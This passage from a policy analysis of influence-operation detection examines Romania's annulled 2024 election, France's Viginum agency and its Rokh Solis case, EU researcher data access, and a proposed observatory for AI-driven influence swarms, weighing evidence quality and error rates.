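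Rubio had also promised to publish the center's files as proof. Two Democratic senators, Chris Murphy and Jeanne Shaheen, asked that any release protect the names of employees and contractors, according to Capitol Releases. On August 21, 2026, Rogers posted a selection of documents in a 19-post thread on X. She had first tried to give them to an online activist who supports the administration, but the activist made the attempt public and called the files "nothingburgers".

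The thread, posted from an official account, attacked several American researchers by name. One of them, Nina Jankowicz, described it as a smear campaign by a government against its own citizens (Jankowicz 2026, *Government By and For the Trolls*). Roth had made much the same objection to Hamilton 68, saying that people had no way to answer a public accusation.

Five days after the thread, a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to investigate foreign propaganda and coordinated influence campaigns, map bot networks, and work with universities and civil society.

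### What outside review used to do

The dispute was about tips sent to platforms before they acted, but the Stanford team's larger activity was analysing networks that platforms had already removed. Companies, mainly Twitter, gave researchers the posts and account details from those networks. Between 2019 and 2024 the observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations, or about one a month, as DiResta recalls. They covered networks linked to Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan, and one run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. A front for the American government would have had little reason to publish the analysis of the Pentagon-linked network.

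These reviews checked attribution and reach, which a company is badly placed to check itself. A platform may know from login records that a network operates from China without knowing who runs it or whether the government ordered it. Researchers could look for the same operators on other platforms and websites, and DiResta says their findings sometimes supported the company's description and sometimes did not. The reviews also checked reach for the Twitter networks of 2022, most of whose tweets got no likes.

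Like Meta's takedown reports, the reviews could not measure sensitivity. They could reveal some false positives, since anyone reading the removed accounts' posts could notice those of a genuine activist. But the company chose what to release, and researchers who depended on its goodwill for more data may have been slow to criticize it.

Some checking still happens, but Linvill had to find the data-center accounts on X without a data set from the company. Under the older arrangement, Twitter would have supplied one, and the public might have learned within days how small the audience was.

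Reviewing a takedown carries little of the risk that made the tips contentious. The platform has already removed the accounts, so a researcher who reads their posts doesn't cause anyone to lose an account, and may find one that should be restored. A government that objected to officials flagging posts could have ended the tips and kept the reviews.

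## Romania's annulled election: acting on an early assessment

Someone wrongly put on an American list of suspicious accounts could lose their reputation or their account. The consequences were greater in Romania, where an early intelligence assessment led the Constitutional Court to annul a presidential election between its two rounds. Two years later, investigators have confirmed parts of that assessment and cast doubt on one part, but the most important questions remain open.

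### Twelve days

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on November 24, 2024, with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had put him below 1% about three weeks earlier and at 10.6% in the last days before the vote. He was to face Elena Lasconi, another critic of the established parties, in a run-off. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) gives most of the dates that followed:

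| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 28 | President Klaus Iohannis convenes the national defense council to review intelligence on the election; the Constitutional Court orders a recount |
| December 2 | The Court confirms the first-round result |
| December 4 | Iohannis declassifies the intelligence notes |
| December 6 | The Court annuls the whole election |
| December 8 | Planned date of the run-off |
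| December 21 | Planned end of Iohannis's term |

The recount was the only formal check before the annulment. Romania Insider's *Romania’s Constitutional Court issues unprecedented ruling to recount all votes* (2024) reports that it followed a losing candidate's claim of fraud. It could show only whether officials had counted the ballots correctly, while the intelligence notes mainly concerned the campaign, so it could neither support nor refute them. International IDEA's *Romania* (2024) records that Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off when the Court reversed itself four days later.

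### What the intelligence notes alleged

The central allegation, made in the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), was that a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts directly associated with Georgescu's campaign became very active two weeks before the vote. The service found no shared internet addresses among the accounts and took this as a sign of a deliberate method.

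That inference is weak, because 25,000 genuine supporters would also have separate addresses. Suppose real supporters would always show this pattern and a hidden network would show it half the time. Finding the pattern should then halve the odds that the accounts were a hidden network.

The evidence of coordination was better. A Telegram channel told Georgescu's supporters which hashtags to use and how to alter videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. But TikTok told the authorities that only 76 of the 1,183 accounts that used one campaign hashtag in all their videos existed solely to promote him. It said the rest belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. If so, treating all 1,183 as fake would have been correct for at most 6% of them.

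The evidence on money was strongest. Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero. TikTok confirmed that a user called "bogpr", whom the service identified as Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to users who promoted Georgescu. The *Information Note* from Romania's Ministry of Internal Affairs described a second payment scheme, in which about 130 influencers posted scripted videos about the ideal president under a hashtag meaning "balance and verticality". Commenters, some apparently using fake accounts, then added Georgescu's name. Most of the influencers didn't know they were promoting him.

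The notes were much weaker on who was behind all this:

| Allegation | Support in the notes | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 accounts formed a campaign network | A sudden rise in activity; no published list of accounts | Mostly inference |
| Supporters coordinated on Telegram | A named channel and its instructions | Evidence |
| "bogpr" paid Georgescu's promoters | TikTok's confirmation of the user and the sum | Evidence |
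| Someone paid influencers through an online marketplace | The rates, script and hashtags | Evidence of payment; client unknown |
| A state directed the TikTok campaign | The word "allegedly", and a resemblance to a Russian campaign in Ukraine | Inference |
| A state attacked election computers | More than 85,000 attempted attacks, with their scale and methods | Evidence of attacks; inference about the attacker |

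In its *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), the Romanian Intelligence Service admitted that it had no "clear data on the attacker or on the impact on the electoral process". Another agency, which ran part of the election's computer systems, publicly contradicted the service's account of cyberattacks, according to Spotmedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections*. The note also includes TikTok's view that the accounts were essentially coordinated volunteers. It describes their posting as "swarming", but this was done by people following instructions, not by an AI swarm.

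The Romanian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) explained why Moscow would want to interfere and how it had done so elsewhere, but gave no evidence linking Russia to Georgescu's TikTok campaign. A motive and a history of similar acts justify an investigation, but both were already present before the campaign came to light, so they don't show that Russia ran it.

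The timing of the surge also counts against the allegation. The Interior Ministry found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day, and it said the jump to hundreds of millions of views came after November 25. By then Georgescu was the surprise winner, and many people would have been looking him up.

### What TikTok removed

TikTok's own findings changed several times. In a statement that November, TikTok (2024) had found no covert influence operation around the election in recent weeks and no foreign influence. It then reported a series of removals, most of which it lists in a post that TikTok (2024) first published on the day of the annulment and updated until January:

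| Removed or announced | Accounts | Whom the network promoted | Run from |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 29 | 78 | Georgescu | Romania |
| November 29 | 12 | Mircea Geoană, another independent | Romania |
| December 17 | 4,453 | Mainly the far-right party AUR, and Georgescu to a smaller extent | Turkey |
| January 7, 2025 | 22,764 more in the same network | As above | Director unknown |

Bloomberg's *TikTok Removes Covert Network Linked to Romanian Candidate* (2024) supplies the exact date of the first two removals, five days after the vote.

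The last two rows total 27,217 accounts, close to the intelligence service's 25,000, but they may not be the same accounts. TikTok reported a network that posted comments, mainly for AUR, from accounts with about three followers each. It concluded that someone had paid a seller of fake engagement to run the network. The service described accounts tied to Georgescu's own campaign, and its list has never been public, so outsiders can't compare the two sets of accounts.

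Critics of the annulment often cite only TikTok's early denials. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, quotes TikTok's December 7, 2024, message to the European Commission that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of a 25,000-account network associated with the campaign. The report's summary omits the 27,217 accounts that TikTok announced the following month. TikTok's early searches had evidently missed most of the fake accounts, so its quick denial was not reliable either.

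### The party that paid for the influencers

About two weeks after the annulment, the Romanian news site Snoop.ro reported that the tax authority had traced the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL), a mainstream party with its own candidate. Euronews (2024) quotes a source at the tax authority who was shocked that public money given to the party had promoted someone else. The communications company Kensington had chosen 130 influencers and supplied the script, and the videos drew 2.4 million views.

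Kensington denied promoting Georgescu and announced a criminal complaint. Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu* reports that Kensington had picked a slightly different hashtag, which someone changed on the influencer marketplace without its involvement. It remains unclear who changed the hashtag, and whether Georgescu's supporters hijacked the campaign or the party's contractors bungled it.

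The Interior Ministry had called this same campaign "identical" to a Russian operation in Ukraine. Both did pay small influencers to follow a script without knowing who the client was, but ordinary marketing companies work that way too. The main example linking the TikTok campaign to Russian methods therefore appears to have been a domestic party's advertising.

But the finding doesn't explain Georgescu's success. IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* concluded that PNL's money "catapulted" him into prominence. However, his top dozen hashtags drew 1.4 billion views in Romania and abroad, according to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), and the party's 2.4 million views are less than 0.2% of that. The finding also has no bearing on the Telegram channel or Peșchir's payments.

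### What prosecutors and the Commission have found since

VSquare reported that prosecutors charged Peșchir in 2025 with 265 counts of voter bribery totaling $879,000, more than twice the sum in the intelligence note.

In September 2025 the general prosecutor, Alex Florența, presented the most detailed public case for Russian involvement. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports that he named four companies with links to Russia that had targeted Romanians. The Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election* (2026) adds that the network used more than 2,000 Facebook pages and copies of trusted news sites. It built audiences with anti-government material, then allegedly turned to supporting Georgescu near polling day. This evidence supports the suspicion of Russian interference,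 but it does not confirm the claim about 25,000 TikTok accounts, because much of the activity took place on other platforms. The prosecutor did not show how many votes the activity changed.

Prosecutors also sent Georgescu to trial over an alleged coup plot, but they date the key meeting to December 7, the day after the annulment, so the meeting could not have justified the Court's decision.

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act in December 2024. They cover the risk of people manipulating TikTok's recommendations and the company's policies on political ads and paid political content, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). The Commission called TikTok "extremely cooperative" in February 2026 (AFP, 2026), but the case has produced no finding. In October 2026 a spokesman said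 the Commission was still requesting evidence and that TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026)). The Commission's accusation in November 2026 that TikTok draws users into "rabbit holes" concerns a separate matter.

AI plays a small part in the documented record. According to *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025), the Court referred to the misuse of "artificial intelligence" in the campaign. The notes from the Interior Ministry and the domestic intelligence service describe influencers, volunteers, fake accounts and TikTok's algorithms, but give no example of AI-made material. The foreign intelligence note discusses AI only among Russia's general methods. Florența described AI-generated messages in the wider Russian campaign, but without public figures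 for how many there were or who saw them.

### Was annulment justified?

The best argument for annulment holds whether or not Russia was involved. A candidate who declared no spending had benefited from large undisclosed payments, and his videos lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising. The Court reasoned that this deprived voters of accurate information and other candidates of equal treatment. On November 20 the election bureau had tried a milder measure, ordering the removal of unlabeled material, but the intelligence service found that some remained visible in Romania on election day. Waiting was also risky, because a president elected through an unlawful campaign would be hard to remove.

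Critics reply that the Court never showed these violations changed the result. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in 2025 that courts should annul elections only as a last resort, when clear evidence shows irregularities affected the outcome. It thought this especially hard to show for online campaigning. The Green European Journal notes that Lasconi also ran against the political establishment, which suggests that many voters wanted a change for their own reasons. Stefan Hofmann, who heads a German political foundation's office in Romania, suggested that the authorities could have disqualified Georgescu and let the run-off proceed. That would have punished the candidate for his financing without discarding everyone's vote, though it isn't clear that the law allowed it.

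Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected it in 2025. The judges held that the right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights applies to electing a legislature, not a Romanian president. They did not examine whether the evidence justified the annulment.

The official explanation has shifted too. President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeated election in May 2025, promised a detailed report but had not published one by late November 2026. On November 27 he said that the Court had annulled the election over undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*). Within hours he clarified that Russia may still have tried to interfere (Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*). His account fits the published summaries of the ruling, which focus on algorithms, labeling and money. But many Romanians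 had heard for two years that Russia was the reason.

### Public trust afterward

In an IRES poll soon after the annulment, 62% of respondents called it a bad decision. Trust in the presidency fell from nearly 35% in July 2025 to about 28% in January 2026, and trust in parliament from 14.5% to just under 12%, according to the pollster INSCOP. In a CURS poll that January, Georgescu was the country's most trusted politician, at 36%. AUR, whose leaders call the annulment a coup, led the voting-intention polls with about 38%.

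The annulment probably contributed to the distrust, but the polls can't show how much. Trust had been declining before 2024, and the government was also raising taxes and cutting spending. The IRES poll is the most direct evidence because it covered the decision itself.

The dispute has continued. Prosecutors opened a criminal case on the annulment in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints, according to Marin (2026), in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*. In November AUR presented its own 432-page report (Coșlea (2026), in *Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). There was no official account to compare it with, so voters had mostly the accusers' version.

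### What a confirmation step would have looked like

After a health alarm, investigators call patients and test samples before they name a cause. The Romanian authorities could have checked each allegation separately in a similar way.

The intelligence service could have given its list of 25,000 accounts to TikTok and a few outside reviewers, who could have checked the login records, payments and posting history of 400 accounts drawn at random. If 60% of the sample had been real supporters, the margin of error would have been about five percentage points. At an hour per account, ten reviewers would have needed a week. Investigators could have asked the marketplace who had paid for the influencers' posts, as the tax authority apparently did later. The agencies that disagreed about cyberattacks could have compared their logs.

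The Court had two days between the declassification and its ruling, and four before the run-off. That was too little for most of these checks. The dates on which answers did arrive suggest how long a delay would have had to be:

| Question | When an answer became public | Time after the planned run-off |
|---|---|---|
| Did "bogpr" pay Georgescu's promoters? | December 4, 2024 | Before it |
| Who paid for the influencer campaign? | About December 22, 2024 | Two weeks |
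| How large was the fake-comment network? | January 7, 2025 | One month |
| Did Russian-linked companies target Romanian voters? | September 16, 2025 | Nine months |
| Did TikTok break EU law? | Still open in October 2026 | Nearly two years or more |

A month's postponement of the run-off would therefore have been long enough to answer the questions about money and accounts, but not the one about Russia. The end of Iohannis's term on December 21 did not necessarily prevent a delay, since the Court kept him in office until his successor took the oath. It is less clear whether the Court could lawfully have postponed only the run-off. A delay would also have left the country in uncertainty, and it might encourage a foreign government to disrupt elections merely by arousing suspicion. Annulment gives the same encouragement and also discards the votes.

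Even perfect records of accounts and payments could not have shown how many people would have voted differently without the campaign, so a court that required proof of a changed outcome would have had to let the run-off proceed. If illegal financing was sufficient grounds for annulment, the court needed to confirm only the payments and Georgescu's declaration of zero spending. TikTok had already confirmed the payments on November 28.

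## France's VIGINUM and the proposed AI Influence Observatory

Romania's central claim about TikTok rested on a list of accounts that its intelligence service never published. France created an agency, Viginum, in July 2021 to detect foreign interference in online debate. Viginum analyzes public posts and publishes much of its evidence. It belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, and had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in mid-2026 (Marie and Morin-Desailly, 2026, *Rapport d'information sur le bouclier européen de la démocratie*, a report for the French Senate).

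### A test with four parts

Viginum classifies something as foreign digital interference only if it meets four conditions, which Viginum (2025) lists in its activity report for 2024:

- The content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
- Someone spreads it, or intends to spread it, artificially or automatically, on a massive scale and deliberately.
- A foreign state or a foreign non-state body is directly or indirectly involved.
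- It could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.

Requiring all four conditions makes false accusations rarer but missed operations more common. Suppose analysts recognize each condition in 90% of real operations and wrongly see it in 10% of innocent networks. If the judgments are independent, the test catches 66% of the operations and flags one innocent network in 10,000. But the judgments are probably not independent. An immigrant association whose members all share a mistaken story from their home country could look misleading, coordinated and foreign at once.

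The first condition requires a state agency to judge whether content is true, something Meta avoids in its rules on coordinated inauthentic behavior. The word "manifestly" limits this judgment to clear cases, but an operation that spreads accurate stories through fake accounts might not meet the condition. The Chinese campaign against American data centers, which linked to genuine news about electricity prices, would have been a borderline case.

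The third condition excludes purely domestic campaigns, such as the one a Romanian party paid for. Analysts still read French citizens' posts, because they have to read an account's posts before they can tell whether a foreigner runs it.

### What the analysts may read and keep

A decree of December 2021 governs what Viginum may collect. According to the agency's 2024 report, it may collect only public content from platforms with more than five million visitors a month in France. The agency publishes a list of these platforms, which then had 16 entries, including Facebook, TikTok, Telegram, YouTube and the video-game forum Jeuxvideo.com. Analysts may collect posts that a reader needs an account to see, but not content from closed groups or private messages. They may not use face or voice recognition, and they must delete the data within four months.

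The four-month limit protects people whom analysts examine by mistake, but it makes long baselines harder to build. Wieland and colleagues needed six years of hospital records to keep the false-alarm rate steady across seasons, and an analyst who must delete everything after four months can't compare posts from one campaign with posts from the previous one. Anonymous daily totals might solve the problem, since the decree governs personal data.

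In February 2026 a decree revised Viginum's mission. The mission now refers to public data on online platforms, search engines and "online interfaces", a term that in EU law includes websites and apps.

An eight-member ethics and scientific committee monitors Viginum. At the end of 2024 its president was a member of the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, and the other members included two journalists, a diplomat, a magistrate and a computer scientist. The committee receives every analysis Viginum produces, can make recommendations and publishes an annual report. However, it cannot overrule the agency, and it is attached to the same official who oversees Viginum.

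Viginum has no power to order removals. The agency sends technical evidence about networks to companies such as X, Google, Meta and TikTok, and sometimes asks them to delete accounts or pages. The companies decide whether to comply, although a request from the prime minister's services carries more weight than one from an ordinary user.

Other parts of the government decide how to respond to what Viginum finds. Marie and Morin-Desailly learned on a visit to the agency that officials meet every two weeks to discuss this. The foreign ministry can answer an operation publicly, and the armed forces ministry can respond in ways the state would not acknowledge. Health departments have no equivalent of the second option, and outsiders can't judge whether a secret response was proportionate.

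### Fake enemies in a local election

In March 2026 Viginum detected a network it named Rokh Solis, which was attacking the left-wing party La France Insoumise before the municipal elections of March 15 and 22. The main targets were Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. Viginum's technical report explains how analysts connected websites that looked unrelated.

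Four of the sites appeared between February 9 and 19, including a blog by a supposed former colleague of one candidate and a guide that told Muslims which candidates to vote for. All four used Cloudflare, a service that hides a website's real internet address. They also ran on WordPress, publishing software with a "pingback" feature that lets one site notify another of a link. A WordPress server that receives a pingback request may reply directly and so reveal its address. The analysts used this to find that the blog and the voting guide shared a server. Images on three of the sites also carried the same author's name, and the sites used the same design template. Viginum concluded with high confidence that the four sites belonged together.

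Two more sites created a false conflict. One used the name of a banned Islamist group and praised the voting guide, while the other claimed to represent Catholic nationalists and warned against it. VIGINUM thinks the operators wanted to provoke an argument about Muslims in France.

The agency judged that Rokh Solis met all four conditions, though the evidence is better for some than for others:

| Condition | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
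|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | Accusations of serious crimes, a letter falsely attributed to a candidate, and a page impersonating a child-protection charity | Some material about Guiraud attacked his views on Palestinians, which real opponents could also do |
| Artificial spread | 500 Facebook pages and accounts that liked a page's first post on the day it appeared; 21 accounts that posted the same link at about midnight, within two minutes | Little |
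| Foreign involvement | Hebrew characters in one site's metadata; a TikTok account located in Israel; posts and hashtags shared with ELNET, a pro-Israel organization | Someone could plant Hebrew characters, and French citizens can share ELNET's posts |
| Harm to national interests | Attacks on candidates during an election | Few people saw the material before the vote |

The technical evidence led investigators to Blackcore, a private Israeli entity with no legal status whose methods resembled the campaign's. One heading in the technical report describes an Israeli company as "probably" behind the campaigns, but according to the summary, Viginum could not determine the operators' exact role. The published evidence also doesn't establish who paid. If a French customer hired a foreign company, the campaign would probably still meet the third condition, since indirect involvement is enough.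 A finding of foreign interference in this legal sense therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a foreign government was responsible.

Viginum says only that it detected the network in March, but its analysts recorded that an Instagram account disappeared during the day on March 5, so they were probably watching by then. That was 24 days after the first sites appeared and ten days before the first round of voting. Few published cases allow even this rough an estimate of how quickly a network was detected.

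### "Where is the report?"

Journalists reported much of the case before Viginum did. Le Monde described the operation in March, and Reuters reported in May that French authorities were examining Blackcore's role, according to Middle East Eye (2026). The French news site Blast wrote that Viginum's technical report largely confirmed what the newspapers Libération and Haaretz had already published.

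In parliament on May 20, Piquemal, who had lost in Toulouse, accused the government of redacting and shelving the report (Mediacités (2026)). The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, replied that the government had been very transparent and that a network of agencies had published regular bulletins during the election. The Assemblée nationale's record of the exchange shows other deputies interrupting to ask where the report was. Viginum published its general report on the elections on June 11, 81 days after the second round.

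The US Global Engagement Center had the opposite problem in 2020, when it announced thousands of fake accounts before Twitter had finished checking them. France issued a short notice during the campaign and published the evidence later, which is closer to what health departments do. But the gap was so long that voters and candidates had to rely on press reports for most of the details, and some came to suspect a cover-up.

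Publishing quickly also has drawbacks. In August 2026, pro-Russian operators targeted the politicians Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal with fake material before the 2027 presidential election. The story received wide coverage, but very few internet users had seen the material directly, according to RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026). Most people who heard the false claims may have heard them from journalists debunking them.

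Some operators appear to seek this attention. A pro-Russian operation that Viginum calls Matriochka used one group of accounts to post fake news reports on X and a second group to send them to journalists and fact-checkers, usually with a request to investigate. Viginum counted several hundred targeted accounts in more than sixty countries. It thinks one likely aim was to overwhelm fact-checkers with work.

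### What Viginum's totals can show

In 2024 Viginum detected 259 cases of inauthentic activity and linked 174 of them (67%) to foreign interference. This share can't be compared with the much lower figures for disease alarms, because the 259 cases had already passed a first check for inauthentic behavior. The other 85 weren't necessarily mistakes, since they may include domestic or commercial operations and cases with too little evidence to classify. Measuring Viginum's precision would require reviewing the 174 cases to find what share really were foreign interference.

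In October 2026 Nuñez said that about a hundred foreign digital operations had targeted the presidential election since the summer (David (2026), in *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*). A hundred operations in about four months is a rate of about 300 a year, compared with 174 in 2024. Operators may have become more active, but a larger team should also find more operations. Viginum has grown from 56 staff at the end of 2024, and the government decided in June to give it still more resources (Paquette (2026), in *Ingérences étrangères*). The minister may also have counted differently from the agency.

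Viginum found four foreign operations aimed at the March municipal elections and linked two of them to pro-Russian networks. The other two came from networks it first identified during those elections, one of which it named Hydras Danbau, according to IRIS (2026), a French research institute. The agency told the senators that about 80% of its activity goes into tracking about fifty major networks it already knows. If only a fifth of its work goes into looking for new networks, yet they accounted for half of the March cases, Viginum is probably missing others, though four cases are too few to estimate how many.

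Marie and Morin-Desailly call Viginum a model for other countries and say that their visit confirmed its excellence. They cite cases such as a Chinese network that used ChatGPT and automation software to rewrite state-media articles for French-speaking readers. Analysts recognized it partly by its unusually uniform style. The case shows that Viginum can find some AI-driven operations, but a visit and a list of successes aren't enough to estimate its error rate. An outside team could estimate that rate by rechecking a random sample of the 259 cases and planting harmless test networks in the data analysts examine.

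### Britain's unit and its domestic critics

The British government's Counter Disinformation Unit, set up in 2019, also examined public posts, but its work wasn't limited to foreign operations. During the pandemic it looked for false claims about Covid-19, many of which came from people in Britain.

In January 2023 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published *Ministry of Truth*, which drew on freedom-of-information requests and on files that people had obtained about themselves. The group reported that the unit and related government teams had recorded lawful criticism of pandemic policy, including comments by the Conservative member of parliament David Davis and the journalist Peter Hitchens.

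Ministers replied that the unit studied trends in public material and did not monitor individuals, and that platforms decided whether to remove anything. The first part of this reply and the group's findings can both be accurate, because an analyst who searches for posts claiming that lockdowns don't work will collect the names of people who made that claim, even if the analyst only wants to know how common it is. A health department avoids this by counting visits without names.

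Later in 2023 the British government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team and described its work in terms of national security and public safety. The new name fits a narrower job, but "public safety" can still cover a lot of domestic speech. France sets a clearer limit by requiring foreign involvement. Neither country's approach fully protects domestic critics from scrutiny, so it matters how long officials keep the records and who can see them. Viginum's deletion deadline helps because deleted records can't be used to embarrass or endanger anyone.

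### Sharing alerts across Europe

EU governments and institutions share information about manipulation campaigns through the Rapid Alert System, a network that the EU's diplomatic service runs. In February 2026 the European Commission added the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which is meant to connect national agencies and experts.

The Centre told Marie and Morin-Desailly in July that it was fully operational. It reported that 15 people were contributing part-time, two had worked there full-time since mid-June, and ten more would follow. It had held one tabletop exercise, during a workshop in March. Members of the European Parliament had asked to visit but had not been able to. The senators concluded that the Centre had no clear plan and had not yet produced tangible results.

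The senators judged the Centre after only four months, and they shared their government's view that it should have been attached to the EU's diplomatic service instead of the Commission's communication department. But the Centre's own staffing figures support their criticism.

The observatory's most useful project may be a working group, led by France, on common definitions and methods. Companies that track malware never agreed on these. If French and Swedish analysts counted operations in the same way, a difference between their totals would be better evidence of what was happening in each country.

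Participation in the Centre is voluntary, and the European Parliament's special committee on the subject warned in June that this could leave some countries less protected than others. A government embarrassed by a campaign, perhaps because its own party benefited, could choose not to tell the Centre about it. By contrast, the WHO can ask a government to verify a report within 24 hours.

### Researchers' right to platform data

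Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal route to the records that platforms hold. It applies to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it has two main parts:

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Researchers, including those at nonprofit organizations | "Vetted" researchers affiliated with a research organization |
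| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | The national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland |
| Permitted purpose | Research on systemic risks in the EU, including risks to elections | The same, and research on how well platforms reduce those risks |
| Main conditions | Independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, data security | The same, and a commitment to publish the results free of charge |

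Requests for platforms' internal data became possible on October 29, 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that asks for a change must propose another way to provide the data or suitable alternative data.

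The Commission has used its powers mainly to enforce access to public data. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok imposed burdensome procedures on researchers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access and for violations involving its paid blue checkmarks and advertising archive.

Internal data matters more for influence operations, because public posts rarely show who controls an account. Researchers could request a random sample of 400 accounts that a platform removed for coordinated deception, along with the login and payment evidence. If they agreed with 360 of the removals, the platform's precision would be about 90%, give or take three percentage points. Researchers could then report the error rate that Meta doesn't publish. The platform might reasonably object that the evidence would teach operators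 how to avoid detection. Researchers could address this concern by examining the records on the platform's own computers and publishing only the totals.

Article 40 also leaves out some important services. Telegram, which Georgescu's supporters and the Burke Institute's promoters both used, was not on the EU's list of very large platforms in July 2026. The senators urged the Commission to establish how many users Telegram really has.

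### An observatory for AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues propose an international "AI Influence Observatory" to collect and compare evidence about malicious AI swarms, which they define as groups of AI agents with lasting identities and shared goals. The observatory would be a network of academic groups, nongovernmental organizations and multilateral institutions. It would use narrowly defined, privacy-preserving data, along with reports from civil society, journalists and whistleblowers. Approved researchers could analyze the data in a controlled environment.

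The proposed observatory, an impartial multilateral body, would investigate severe cross-border incidents and publish verified reports. National regulators could then use these reports as evidence for penalties or economic sanctions. The observatory would not punish anyone, but this may matter little to people named in a report that leads to sanctions.

The proposal is also unclear about who would be in charge. Schroeder and colleagues describe a distributed network in one passage, but their conclusion calls on governments to launch the observatory. A body that governments create and pay for would have better access to data and intelligence, but governments could also control it more easily.

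Most detection would happen on the platforms, through the continuous, publicly audited monitoring that Schroeder and colleagues recommend. They expect operators to adapt by imitating real grassroots movements, so they aim to make swarms more expensive and easier to discover, not to stop them all. They would also test the detectors on simulated swarms, but the failed simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggests that the simulated users would first have to be as varied as real ones.

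Another proposed tool is an optional "AI shield" that labels posts likely to come from a swarm and lets users hide them. Suppose one post in 1,000 comes from a swarm, and the shield has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Someone who reads 300 posts a day would see about three genuine posts wrongly labeled each day and one swarm post correctly labeled about every four days. Users would soon ignore the labels or distrust real people. The shield would also collect anonymous feedback as an early warning, but Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that swarms could corrupt it by falsely reporting their opponents.

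The most dangerous tool, in their view, is a set of defensive AI agents that post clearly labeled replies to manipulation. A government could use these to drown out dissent. They would accept the agents only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign.

### What the proposal leaves open

The article is a short policy paper, so it understandably omits many details. Three of them would determine how much harm the system did:

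- **Error targets.** The article calls for audits but sets no acceptable rate of false alarms or missed swarms. Continuous monitoring makes this urgent. A detector that wrongly flags only one account in 100,000 each day would flag 1,000 genuine accounts a day on a platform with 100 million users.
- **Appeals.** The article asks for a way to correct mistaken flags but does not specify who would hear an appeal, how quickly, or whether the observatory would correct a published report that proved wrong.
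- **Protection from capture.** Schroeder and colleagues recognize that politicians are often leading sources of misleading information, and that they could use badly designed rules against platforms they dislike. But they don't explain who would choose the observatory's investigators, pay them or settle disagreements among them.

The last problem would be hardest in a multilateral body, because some member governments might run influence operations themselves. Marie and Morin-Desailly raise this concern about the Council of Europe, whose 46 members include countries outside the EU. If an observatory needed unanimous agreement to publish, any member could block a report on itself. If it published by majority vote, a bloc of governments could use it against a rival.

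In June, Schroeder presented the observatory at a webinar held by EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels-based nonprofit. The organizers described it as a flagship proposal and listed possible components for studying the problem together, including a shared classification of swarms, a collection of documented cases, simulations and prototype AI shields.

The collection of cases would be the easiest part to build first because it could start from operations that companies and agencies have already made public, without scanning anyone's account. Each entry would be more useful if it recorded the dates of the first post and the first alarm, who found the operation, how many people saw it, and any later correction. Reach matters because large operations can have little effect. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material, with no detectable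 change in opinions or turnout.
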